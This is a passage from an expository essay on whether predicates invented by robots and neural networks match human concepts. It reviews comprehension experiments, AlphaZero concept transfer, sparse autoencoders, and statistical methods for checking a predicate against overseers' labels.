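People and machines have different goals and different bodies, which is one reason to doubt that their biases are alike. A robot with a magnetic gripper has much use for a predicate that separates the knife from the other three objects, but little use for one that picks out which of them hold a drink.

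Koepke and colleagues connect this to an older idea from biology. In 1934, Jakob von Uexküll and Georg Kriszat described each animal as living in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's consists largely of temperature differences, and a bat's of echoes. The psychologist James Gibson later proposed that what an animal can do shapes what it perceives. Konidaris and colleagues proved a similar point for robots, showing that the symbols a robot needs for planning depend on its skills.

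Even when people and machines share a concept, they can apply it to different objects. Anyone with hands understands "small enough to pick up", but in the Tools environment the limit depends on the gripper. A person who saw a robot's predicate with that name might well expect it to be true of a box that the robot can't lift.

Someone who believes in natural abstractions could reply that purposes only determine which of the world's regularities a learner learns about. A robot that doesn't handle hot things may ignore temperature, but if it needs the concept, it will find the same one we did. This seems plausible for a symbol like AtLeftWall, but less so for NotOnAnyBlock, which was needed because of a flaw in a search heuristic, not because of anything in the world.

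### Are some predicates more natural than others?

Quine and the philosopher David Lewis both responded to puzzles like grue by denying that all predicates have equal status, but they gave different accounts of what sets some predicates apart.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), Quine explained why people generalize with "green" rather than "grue" partly by a sense of similarity they are born with, by which green things resemble one another and grue things don't. He thought this sense works fairly well because natural selection removed creatures whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions.

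A machine would end up with the same sense of similarity as people only if its training exerted similar pressure. Training penalises whatever raises the loss, which may have little to do with what endangered our ancestors. A machine could pick up some of the human sense of similarity from text written by people, but it would then be inheriting that sense rather than discovering it independently. Quine also didn't think our sense of similarity was ideal. Colour is striking to people but matters little in physics, and science gradually replaces everyday similarities with better ones.

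Quine also noticed that the negation of a natural predicate need not be natural. Black ravens support the claim that all ravens are black, but a green leaf hardly seems to support the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. Machine learning methods may not favor natural predicates over their negations. IVNTR, the neural system described earlier, finds a predicate and its negation equally easily.

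Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that the difference between predicates like "green" and "grue" lies in the world. If every set of things counts as a property, he wrote, properties "carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". He therefore distinguished a small number of natural properties, which make things genuinely alike and give them their causal powers. Naturalness comes in degrees, and "green" is much more natural than "grue".

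Lewis used naturalness to explain how words get their meanings. Many interpretations fit everything a speaker says and does, but the best one also assigns the most natural meanings available. Some objects are likewise more natural things for a name to refer to than others. Bruce the cat is a good candidate because the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly where he ends. A cat-shaped portion of whatever is a few steps behind Bruce has no such boundary.

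This reply assumes that an objective difference in naturalness exists, and Lewis accepts that some philosophers may have to take it as a basic fact. Even if it exists, a learning program need not favour natural properties. Lewis's account is mostly about how to interpret a thinker. It includes a principle of charity, under which we should credit others with beliefs that would be reasonable given the life they have led, such as that emeralds are green rather than grue. This is sensible for people, but if an overseer interprets IVNTR's P1_1 as "hand empty" because that is the most reasonable meaning, the overseer has assumed the match they wanted to check.

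Most predicates in safety rules are also far from the clearest examples of naturalness, which many philosophers take to be the chemical elements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*. Two chemists on different planets might both discover gold, but we can't infer from this that two robots would both arrive at the concept "within reach".

### Does one network have a single list of concepts?

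If a network had one true list of concepts, people could compare it with their own. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to find this list for language models. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the activity accurately while using few features at once. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word.

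In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features form a canonical list, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained eight autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and used two more for a newer model, Gemma 2.

To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, the researchers added features from a larger one. Some of these made the smaller autoencoder more accurate, so it had been missing information. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 has no similar feature. On text where this feature is active, the smaller autoencoder's error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's (0.29).

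Some features in a larger dictionary are combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary isn't simply more complete. For example, a set of shapes might be red, green or blue, and circles, squares or triangles. A small dictionary can describe them with six features, three for colour and three for shape, and a blue square then activates two. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and a blue square then activates only one. The penalty on active features favours the larger dictionary, although it adds no information.

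Leask and colleagues checked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the features themselves. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the decomposition explained only about 55% of the variation among the features.

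Other researchers have found similar problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features can have several hidden meanings and can overlap.

These results don't prove that a network has no canonical concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. The combinations also come from a penalty in the tool and may not reflect anything in the network. Having several lists doesn't make them alien either, since people use "blue", "square" and "blue square" without seeing any conflict. But whether GPT-2 "has" the concept of Einstein depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

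### Which concepts should match?

Both sides would probably expect machine and human concepts to match best for solid objects, contact and support. A block is a good candidate for a natural abstraction because it has a sharp boundary and its parts move together, so an observer can tell how the whole block is moving from any visible patch of its surface. Contact determines whether a push has any effect, and support determines what falls when somebody removes the block underneath.

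Those who stress purposes would expect these matches mainly for robots that handle objects about the size people handle. They would be less confident about a robot that pours flour, or a vacuum cleaner that never lifts anything and so has little use for "support". They would also expect the details to vary with the sensors, since a camera may register a half-millimetre gap as contact when a pressure sensor would not.

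"Clutter" is a much worse candidate for a shared concept. A cleaner would call ten tools on a bench clutter, but a mechanic would call the bench well prepared. A robot might well invent a predicate that is true when there are too many objects for its arm to get past. That predicate would be good for planning, but it would be false of a mess outside the arm's path.

The concept of harm is partly physical and partly evaluative. Cuts and burns leave physical signs, so a believer in natural abstractions could expect a machine to find a concept of injury. But a surgeon's incision is an injury that usually isn't harmful on balance, and losing a job can be a harm without any injury. To distinguish harm from injury, a machine would have to know what is good for the person. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

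"Consent" seems harder still. The same nod can be consent or not, depending on whether the person understood the question and felt free to refuse. A photograph of the nod can't show this, and a recording of the conversation may not either, so consent would usually fail the redundancy condition. Lewis also doubted that a word like "humility" corresponds to one of the world's basic properties.

Richard Boyd (1991), however, argues in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that many social kinds should be treated like natural kinds if they are important for explanation or prediction. Consent might qualify, because people react very differently to the same act with and without it, so keeping track of consent would help a machine predict their reactions. A language model could also learn a great deal about consent from how people write about it. But the match would then depend on people agreeing with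 one another about what counts as consent, and even legal systems differ on that.

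## Can people understand and use predicates that a machine invented?

A machine's concepts don't have to match its overseers' if the overseers can learn them. Researchers have run only a few experiments on whether people can learn such concepts, with family trees, games and made-up science rather than robots.

### Two measures of understanding

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues borrowed their method from schools, where a child reads a short text and then answers questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility for a given group of people as the group's average accuracy in applying it to new, randomly chosen cases after a brief look at it. Their second measure, recognition, applies to predicates with meaningless names such as p1. It is the share of people who give the predicate its correct public name after studying its definition. A name is public for a group if everyone in the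 group already has the concept, so a name can be public for engineers but not for nurses.

A predicate can score high on one measure and low on the other. Anyone with a calculator can apply the opaque test from the first section, which combines a block's height with the gripper opening, so it is highly comprehensible by this definition, but nobody would have a name for it. An average over random cases can also hide errors on rare ones. An overseer could predict WithinReach correctly 95% of the time and still be wrong whenever somebody leans in.

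### Family relations without their names

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a Prolog course studied programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, in that order. The relation was named p in every program. Some students saw "mother" and "father" in the definitions, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. For each student, two of the four programs included an extra predicate, p1, which meant "parent". For each relation, students answered seven questions, such as whether p(bill, bob) is true, and suggested a name for p before or after the questions.

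Average scores were higher with the familiar names on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (1.55 points out of 7, p = 0.03). It was nearly significant for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.07). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect.

The extra predicate helped most with great-grandparent, where it cuts the program from 32 atoms to 8. Among students who had the unfamiliar names and answered the questions before naming anything, it added about 1.59 points (p = 0.09). For ancestor, where it saves only one atom, students with unfamiliar names did best without it. This fits the idea that an invented predicate helps people when it makes a program much shorter, but the evidence is weak. The researchers made twelve comparisons, testing three factors on each of four relations. If no factor had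 any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

The grandfather result has a further problem. Muggleton and colleagues print the version with the extra predicate as

```
p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)
```

Under this clause, X is a parent of Y's father. That includes Y's paternal grandmother and excludes the maternal grandfather, so the clause does not define grandfather. The correct definition needs father(X,Z) followed by p1(Z,Y). Schmid, Zeller and colleagues print the same faulty clause in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, the first report of the experiment. If the students saw it too, some may have taken it for "grandfather" and answered accordingly. That would fit the finding that, for grandfather, familiar names and the extra predicate together produced scores 2.52 points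 lower than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.017). It seems safest to set the grandfather figures aside, although they include the clearest evidence for familiar names.

Expertise also matters. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly. Schmid and colleagues note that these students gained nothing from familiar names or from the extra predicate.

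### Does finding the right name help?

Students who named a relation correctly answered more questions correctly:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Students who named it wrongly | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The other students gave no name. Guessing every answer would earn about 3 points on average, because five questions had two possible answers and the other two had about four. So the students who misnamed ancestor did about as well as if they had guessed. Many wrong names were too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor. An overseer who made the same mistake would write a rule that covered too few cases or too many.

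The table can't show that finding a name for a predicate makes people understand it. A student who is good at logic will probably do better at both tasks. Using a predicate can also help people name it, since someone who has just worked out that p(bill, bob) is true and p(bob, bill) is false has learned something about what p means.

The researchers varied the order of the tasks between students, which was the closest thing to a causal test. Having to name the relation first did not generally improve scores. This isn't conclusive, because students can think of a name without being told to. About a third of the students in the London pilot made notes on their question sheets, and some of these notes show that they named the predicates before answering. A better experiment would give the correct name to only a randomly chosen half of the participants.

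The table also concerns p, the whole relation. It doesn't show how many students recognised p1, the part that stands for a machine's invention, as "parent". These students had known what a parent is since early childhood, and recognising a familiar concept behind a strange label is much easier than learning a new one.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it if people who study what the program has learned perform better than people who study only the data. Muggleton and colleagues tested this with 43 students and the chemical version of the grandparent problem. The students had a list of reactions of types q1 and q2, plus five pairs of substances with an "exothermic" relation and five without it.

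Twenty-two of the students first had to find the rule themselves. Thirteen attempted an answer, and one was right. The other 21 in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. After they saw the rules Metagol had learned, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21, who had the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain the whole improvement.

The gain of about three points is a little misleading. An average of 1.76 is lower than guessing would give, presumably because many students chose "don't know", which earned no points. The rules improved on guessing by one or two points.

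The more important limitation is that the students did not have to understand a machine-invented predicate, because Metagol's rules for this trial were the four-clause version, with no predicate for "q1 or q2". The students showed that they could follow a machine's rules in an unfamiliar subject.

### Explanations that leave people worse off

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, used invented predicates and found that explaining them can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program related to Metagol learned how to win in one, two or three moves. The researchers had given it a predicate that counts the lines where a player holds two places and the third is free. To win in two moves, the program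 learned to pick a move that makes an invented predicate, win_2_1, true of the new board, meaning that the player has two such lines and the opponent has none. This closely matches what people who play noughts and crosses call a fork. The rule for winning in three moves needs a chain of four more invented predicates, win_3_1 to win_3_4. Together they mean "threaten a line, let the opponent block it, then make a fork", but none of the four has an obvious name.

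The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who initially played neither very well nor very badly. During training, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had derived from the rules the machine had learned.

| Positions where the player can win in | Effect of the explanations on later play |
|---|---|
| One move | No clear effect |
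| Two moves | Better than without them (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse than without them (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. Multiplying each p-value by three, to correct for testing three kinds of position, gives 0.015 for the harm and 0.084 for the benefit. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm, perhaps because most adults already played well and the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

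Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. One limit is on how much a person has to learn. They assume that people learn rules somewhat as Metagol does, by searching through possible clauses. With m templates, p predicates and at most j atoms in the body of a clause, the number of possible programs with n clauses is about

mⁿ × p^((1 + j) × n)

In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 programs, and four give about a million. The strategy for three moves takes seven clauses when written out, which gives 34 billion. If a program's search space is larger than people can handle, the theory predicts that an explanation will do harm, because they will learn only part of it.

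The other limit is how much mental work a rule takes to apply. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols a person would have to track at each step. A board with nine places counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each place. An explanation should help only if applying the rule takes less work than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move doesn't save work, because a player can just look for the winning move. The rule for winning in two moves does, and it is short enough to learn. The rule for three moves also takes little enough work to apply, but it is too long to learn.

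This explanation accounts for all three results, but partly because the researchers fitted it to them. They estimated how many clauses people can handle (two for the online participants and four for a small group of students) from strategies that participants described in the same study. A proper test would be to set the limit in advance and use it to predict the results for a different game.

Even so, the study suggests that invented predicates can make an overseer's job easier or harder. A predicate like win_2_1 expresses a familiar idea in one symbol, but the chain from win_3_1 to win_3_4 splits a fairly simple plan into pieces without meaningful names, each of which the overseer has to remember.

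### Explanations that language models rate highly

Language models wrote the explanations in a 2025 trial by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative place to test. The best test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a four-four split yields 1 bit of information, a two-six split yields 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split yields 0.54 bits.

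An ILP system learned this strategy with the help of five invented predicates. Language models then described the relevant predicates in plain English and gave them intuitive names. Other language models rated these explanations above the handmade ones from earlier trials. But people who studied the models' explanations did no better than people who had only examples. Short explanations by an expert helped, but only for learners who had started with higher scores. The researchers call these results exploratory.

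They also checked the best-rated explanations by hand before the trial and found that, for one task, some ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a critical error. Today's language models would probably make fewer such mistakes than those of early 2025. The judges also rewarded depth and detail, and detail can overload a learner. That problem may be harder to fix.

People's approval of a rule is also an unreliable guide to whether they can use it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish comprehensible rules, which people can apply correctly, from plausible ones, which people accept as explanations. They collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people in four domains. They found no sign that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people slightly preferred longer ones. The explanations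 that most convince an overseer might therefore be the hardest to use.

Some recent studies still ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) did this with 12 people and two explanations of how an agent had followed its policies. For each explanation, nine people simply said yes, which doesn't show whether they had understood it. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a more revealing task, in which participants study explanations of an image model and then predict its decisions, while a control group predicts them without explanations.

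*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) describes an online experiment that randomly assigns people to four versions of a logical explanation. One version groups irrelevant details together, another removes them, a third does both and the last leaves everything in. A similar experiment could isolate the effect of an invented predicate by comparing rules with and without it.

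### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most ambitious attempt to teach people a machine's own concepts used AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

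They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, which they compare with the activity z inside AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for the v that solves

minimise |v|₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. The concept must therefore be at least as strongly present along the line that AlphaZero chose as along the one it rejected. Minimising |v|₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, keeps most of them at zero. The researchers applied this to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, since a concept that only the stronger version has is more likely to be advanced.

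A position counts as a prototype of the concept if it passes the same inequalities, so each concept also supplies a yes-or-no test, much like a predicate. The researchers then filtered the concepts twice:

- **Teachability:** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version on a concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
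- **Novelty:** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. Many of the other 983 were probably already familiar or applied to only one position, so failing the filters doesn't mean that people could never learn them.

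Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

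The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and this average, the usual formula gives at least about 0.32 across 13 concepts. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest.

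There was also no control group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games instead of a concept's prototypes. Schut and colleagues made this comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, and the prototypes worked better. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think that players this strong are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas all the time. Differences in difficulty between the puzzles could also have affected the scores. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

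The main gap for an overseer is that a person can find AlphaZero's move without knowing when the concept behind it applies. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later allows a queen sacrifice. In another puzzle for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, but nobody asked the grandmasters to sort new positions by whether a concept was present. That would have measured comprehensibility in Muggleton and colleagues' sense. Somebody writing a rule needs to be able to sort cases this way, because the rule must also be right about cases where its predicate is false.

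Concepts of this kind may be common in strong chess programs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represent human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

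### Could overseers learn the machine's vocabulary?

People could probably learn some machine-invented predicates. Most people can understand a short definition made from familiar parts, like the one for a fork. Some of the planning predicates from earlier sections are just as simple, such as "no block is on this target".

A whole vocabulary is harder to understand than a single predicate. Silver and colleagues' robot invented about 21 predicates for its Tools tasks, and a rule may need several of them at once. In the Osnabrück experiment, 64% of the students recognised the grandparent relation. If an overseer had a 64% chance of interpreting each predicate correctly, and the errors were independent, they would get all the predicates in a three-predicate rule right only 26% of the time. Trained overseers would surely do better than students who spent a few minutes on each relation and got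 no feedback. But the students had the advantage of already knowing every concept they were trying to recognise.

Doctors learn thousands of unfamiliar terms, but they have years of practice, colleagues who correct their mistakes, and a vocabulary that changes slowly. A robot's predicates can change whenever engineers retrain it, so learning them would be worth the effort only if the engineers kept the important predicates and their classifiers fixed.

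Neural predicates such as IVNTR's P1_1 have no readable definition, so an overseer would have to learn them from examples. Four of the world's best chess grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves this way, without being able to see which concept they were meant to learn. For a predicate in a safety rule, it seems more realistic to start from a concept the overseer already has and train the machine to detect it.

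## How can one test whether an invented predicate matches a human concept, and correct it?

Overseers can learn a machine's predicate or train the machine to detect a concept of their own. In either case, somebody has to check that the predicate matches the human concept. The obvious way is to show a person a set of states, ask whether the concept applies in each, and count how often the predicate's output matches the person's answer.

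### Agreement with human labels

Suppose a person is within the robot's reach in 1% of states. A predicate that is always false then agrees with the overseer's labels 99% of the time, although it never detects anyone. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the overseer and the predicate would agree if each gave "true" at the same rate as it does now, but independently of the other. For the always-false predicate, this is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The observed agreement is also 0.99, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1.

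Kappa still isn't a good measure of safety, because it doesn't distinguish between missing a person and raising a false alarm. Here are three predicates tested on 10,000 states, with a person within reach in 100 of them:

| Predicate | People missed | False alarms | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 80 | 99.2% | 0.71 |
| Reluctant | 30 | 0 | 99.7% | 0.82 |

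Agreement and kappa are both higher for the predicate that misses 30 people. Kappa also depends on how common the concept is. A classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a kappa of 0.90 if the concept applies in half of the states, but only 0.26 if it applies in 1%. An overseer should therefore ask for the two error rates separately.

### How many states are enough?

If a predicate were wrong in 1% of states, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 independent samples would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 samples without a disagreement put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n samples without a disagreement put it below about 3/n, so showing that a predicate is wrong less than once in 100,000 states takes about 300,000 samples.

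The limit is much worse for misses. If a person is within reach in 1% of states, 300 random states contain about three such cases. Even if the predicate gets all three right, its miss rate could still be as high as 63%, since a predicate with that miss rate would get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37³). The remedy is to collect 300 states in which a person is within reach.

The samples also have to be independent. Three hundred frames from a ten-second video are closer to one sample than to 300. And the limit applies only to the kind of situation sampled, so a test during the day shift provides little evidence about the night shift, when the lights are dimmer and the cleaners come in.

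### People disagree with each other

Overseers may disagree about what "near" means. If one draws the line at 1.0 metre and another at 1.2 metres, and people's distances from the robot are spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, they will disagree in 10% of cases. No predicate can match both overseers perfectly, so agreement between people sets a rough ceiling on a predicate's expected score. The ceiling is only rough because a predicate with its threshold at 1.1 metres would disagree with each overseer in just 5% of cases.

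In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues warn against taking labels from online sources or language models, since these labels can mix several meanings of a word. They suggest training on such general labels first, then adjusting the result with a few labels from the person who will use it. They also note that people often communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so the acceptable mismatch depends on the application.

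### The name transfer game

Counting agreements works only if someone already knows which human concept to compare the predicate with. For a predicate like IVNTR's P1_1, finding that concept is the hard part. Marconato and colleagues describe the process as a game. The player has a display of the machine's internal variables and a set of knobs, each controlling one feature of the scene that the player can name, such as an object's colour or shape. The player turns a knob, watches which variable changes, and gives that variable the knob's name.

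The game works if the machine's variables are aligned with the player's concepts. If G₁ to Gₙ are the human concepts, a machine variable Mⱼ is aligned when

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ)

for a single concept Gᵢ, where Nⱼ is random noise. There are two conditions:

- As long as Gᵢ stays fixed, changing the other concepts does not affect Mⱼ.
- As Gᵢ increases, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

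Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers often treat as a sign of interpretability. Disentanglement alone isn't enough, because a variable might depend only on a person's distance but have the value 3 at half a metre, 1 at one metre and 4 at one and a half. Only the distance knob would change it, but the player couldn't predict its next value.

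For a yes-or-no concept, the second condition is easy to meet, because the variable's average only has to differ between cases where the concept is true and cases where it is false. A predicate that is the exact opposite of the concept passes, so the player must check whether the predicate is reversed. A detector that comes out true 60% of the time when someone is within reach, and 50% of the time otherwise, also passes if its errors are random. An aligned predicate can therefore be too unreliable to use, so the overseer still needs to know its error rates.

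A machine's variables are much easier to name when they are aligned, meaning that each one corresponds to a single human concept. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, changing each aligned variable once is enough to match it to its concept. If the machine has mixed the concepts together, working out the relationship could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or about a million.

In practice, the properties a tester varies are rarely independent. Heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, and someone who steps towards a robot also fills more of the camera image. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, but say that no existing measure of alignment handles them. Trying too few combinations can also mislead the tester. In the Lights Out puzzle, someone who always leaves light 2 off can't distinguish a bit that means "exactly one of lights 1 and 2 is on" from one that means "light 1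 is on".

### Concept leakage

A concept leaks when its value carries information that the concept should not hold. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, a network learns to predict the shape and size of a white figure on a black background from correct labels. The figure is always in the centre of the training images, but near the top right or bottom left corner of the test images. A second model is then trained to predict the corner from the network's values for shape and size alone. If it does better than chance, information about position has leaked into those values.

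This can happen even when every label is correct, because the network usually outputs a number rather than "true" or "false". Suppose a classifier for WithinReach gives 0.97 for people in orange vests and 0.81 for people without them. Both numbers are above 0.5, so both count as true, and the classifier agrees perfectly with the overseer. If dim light lowers every value by 0.35, people in vests still count as within reach (0.62), but people without them do not (0.46).

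Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as

Λ = best average log-likelihood with the concept values − best average log-likelihood without them

Engineers could test for vests by assigning them at random to half of the people and training a second model to predict who is wearing one. Λ would be 0 if the model could only guess, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it were always right and certain. Random assignment matters because if visitors usually stood further away and rarely wore vests, even a perfect WithinReach would help to predict the vests. The test finds only the leaks that somebody thought to look for.

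### What current systems score

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, the source of several tasks in the earlier section on reasoning shortcuts. Systems learn mostly from final answers, and rsbench then compares their concepts with the correct ones. It includes arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles and driving scenes. These are F1 scores for answers and concepts in three of the tasks:

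| System | Digit sums: answers | Digit sums: concepts | Shape patterns: answers | Shape patterns: concepts | Simulated driving: answers | Simulated driving: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

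A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and computes its answer from them. It was the only one of these systems with labels for some of the concepts. CLIP is a large image model trained on captioned pictures. Its concepts are not explicit, so the researchers extracted them afterwards with a tool that can add errors.

Scores have risen since 2024 on the simpler tasks, where Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes corrected most of the concepts. Scores on real dashcam images remain low.

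Rsbench also measures collapse, defined as 1 − (concepts the network uses / total concepts). A network that reads every digit as a 1, 2 or 3 has a collapse of 0.7. A network can confuse every digit and still have a collapse of 0, as long as it uses all ten. Logic Tensor Networks had almost no collapse on the shape patterns, although their concept score was only 0.35.

Another test changes the rule instead of the scene. In the simulated driving task, Bortolotti and colleagues turned the car into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's score for the correct action fell from 0.80 to 0.62, as expected if it had confused the reasons for stopping. This test can mislead too, since CLIP's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 even though it had done poorly on concepts.

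More recently, Song and Hoehndorf tried to correct concepts by adding expert rules to training, such as "a light is never red and green at once" (*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, 2026). If a rule is absolute, any reading that breaks it gets a probability of zero, so one mistaken rule can exclude the correct reading. Song and Hoehndorf instead multiply the weight of such a reading by e^(−βλ), where λ is the importance of the rule and β is the overall strength of the rules. With β = 1 and λ = 2, the reading keeps about 14% of its weight, and clear evidence in the image can still outweigh the rule. They found that the rules help only if they settle something the answers leave open. They also score the network's concepts before applying any rules, since the rules could hide its mistakes.

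All these scores require a list of correct concepts. An invented predicate isn't on any such list until somebody has guessed what it means.

### Changing one thing, and looking for trouble

Engineers can test a guess about a predicate's meaning by changing one fact in a scene and seeing which predicates change value. If P1_1 means "has not grasped the object yet", it should stay true when the gripper closes on nothing. Staged pairs of scenes like this can distinguish between explanations that ordinary data cannot, because in ordinary data the gripper closes only when there is something to grasp. The main difficulty is changing only one fact. For example, moving a person also moves their shadow and may hide a tool from the camera.

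One can also intervene inside the machine. *MAxBench* (2026) does this for language models. It takes the internal pattern that a method has identified as a concept, inserts samples from it into the model's activity, and scores the resulting text for completeness and exclusivity (roughly, whether the pattern covers the whole concept and nothing else). With a planning robot, an engineer could manually set WithinReach to true in an empty room. If the robot's plans stay the same, the planner isn't using the predicate, even if its classifier is accurate.

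An engineer can also search directly for states where the overseer and the predicate disagree. If a predicate is true when somebody is 0 metres away and false when they are 3 metres away, halving the interval seven times, testing the midpoint each time, locates a switching point to within about 2 cm. The engineer can repeat this for people who are sitting, crouching or carrying a box, and ask an overseer about the cases near each switch. This search finds mistakes much faster than random sampling, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate because it deliberately looks for hard cases. In a simulator, it may also find states that could never occur in reality.

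### A robot that asks questions

The robot can run part of this search itself. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) describes a simulated robot that asks an expert questions such as "Is On(block1, block2) true?" The expert names the predicates and gives one true and one false example of each. The robot also gets 50 demonstrations.

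For each predicate, the robot trains ten neural networks with different random starting weights. If p is their average probability that an atom is true, their uncertainty is the entropy

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

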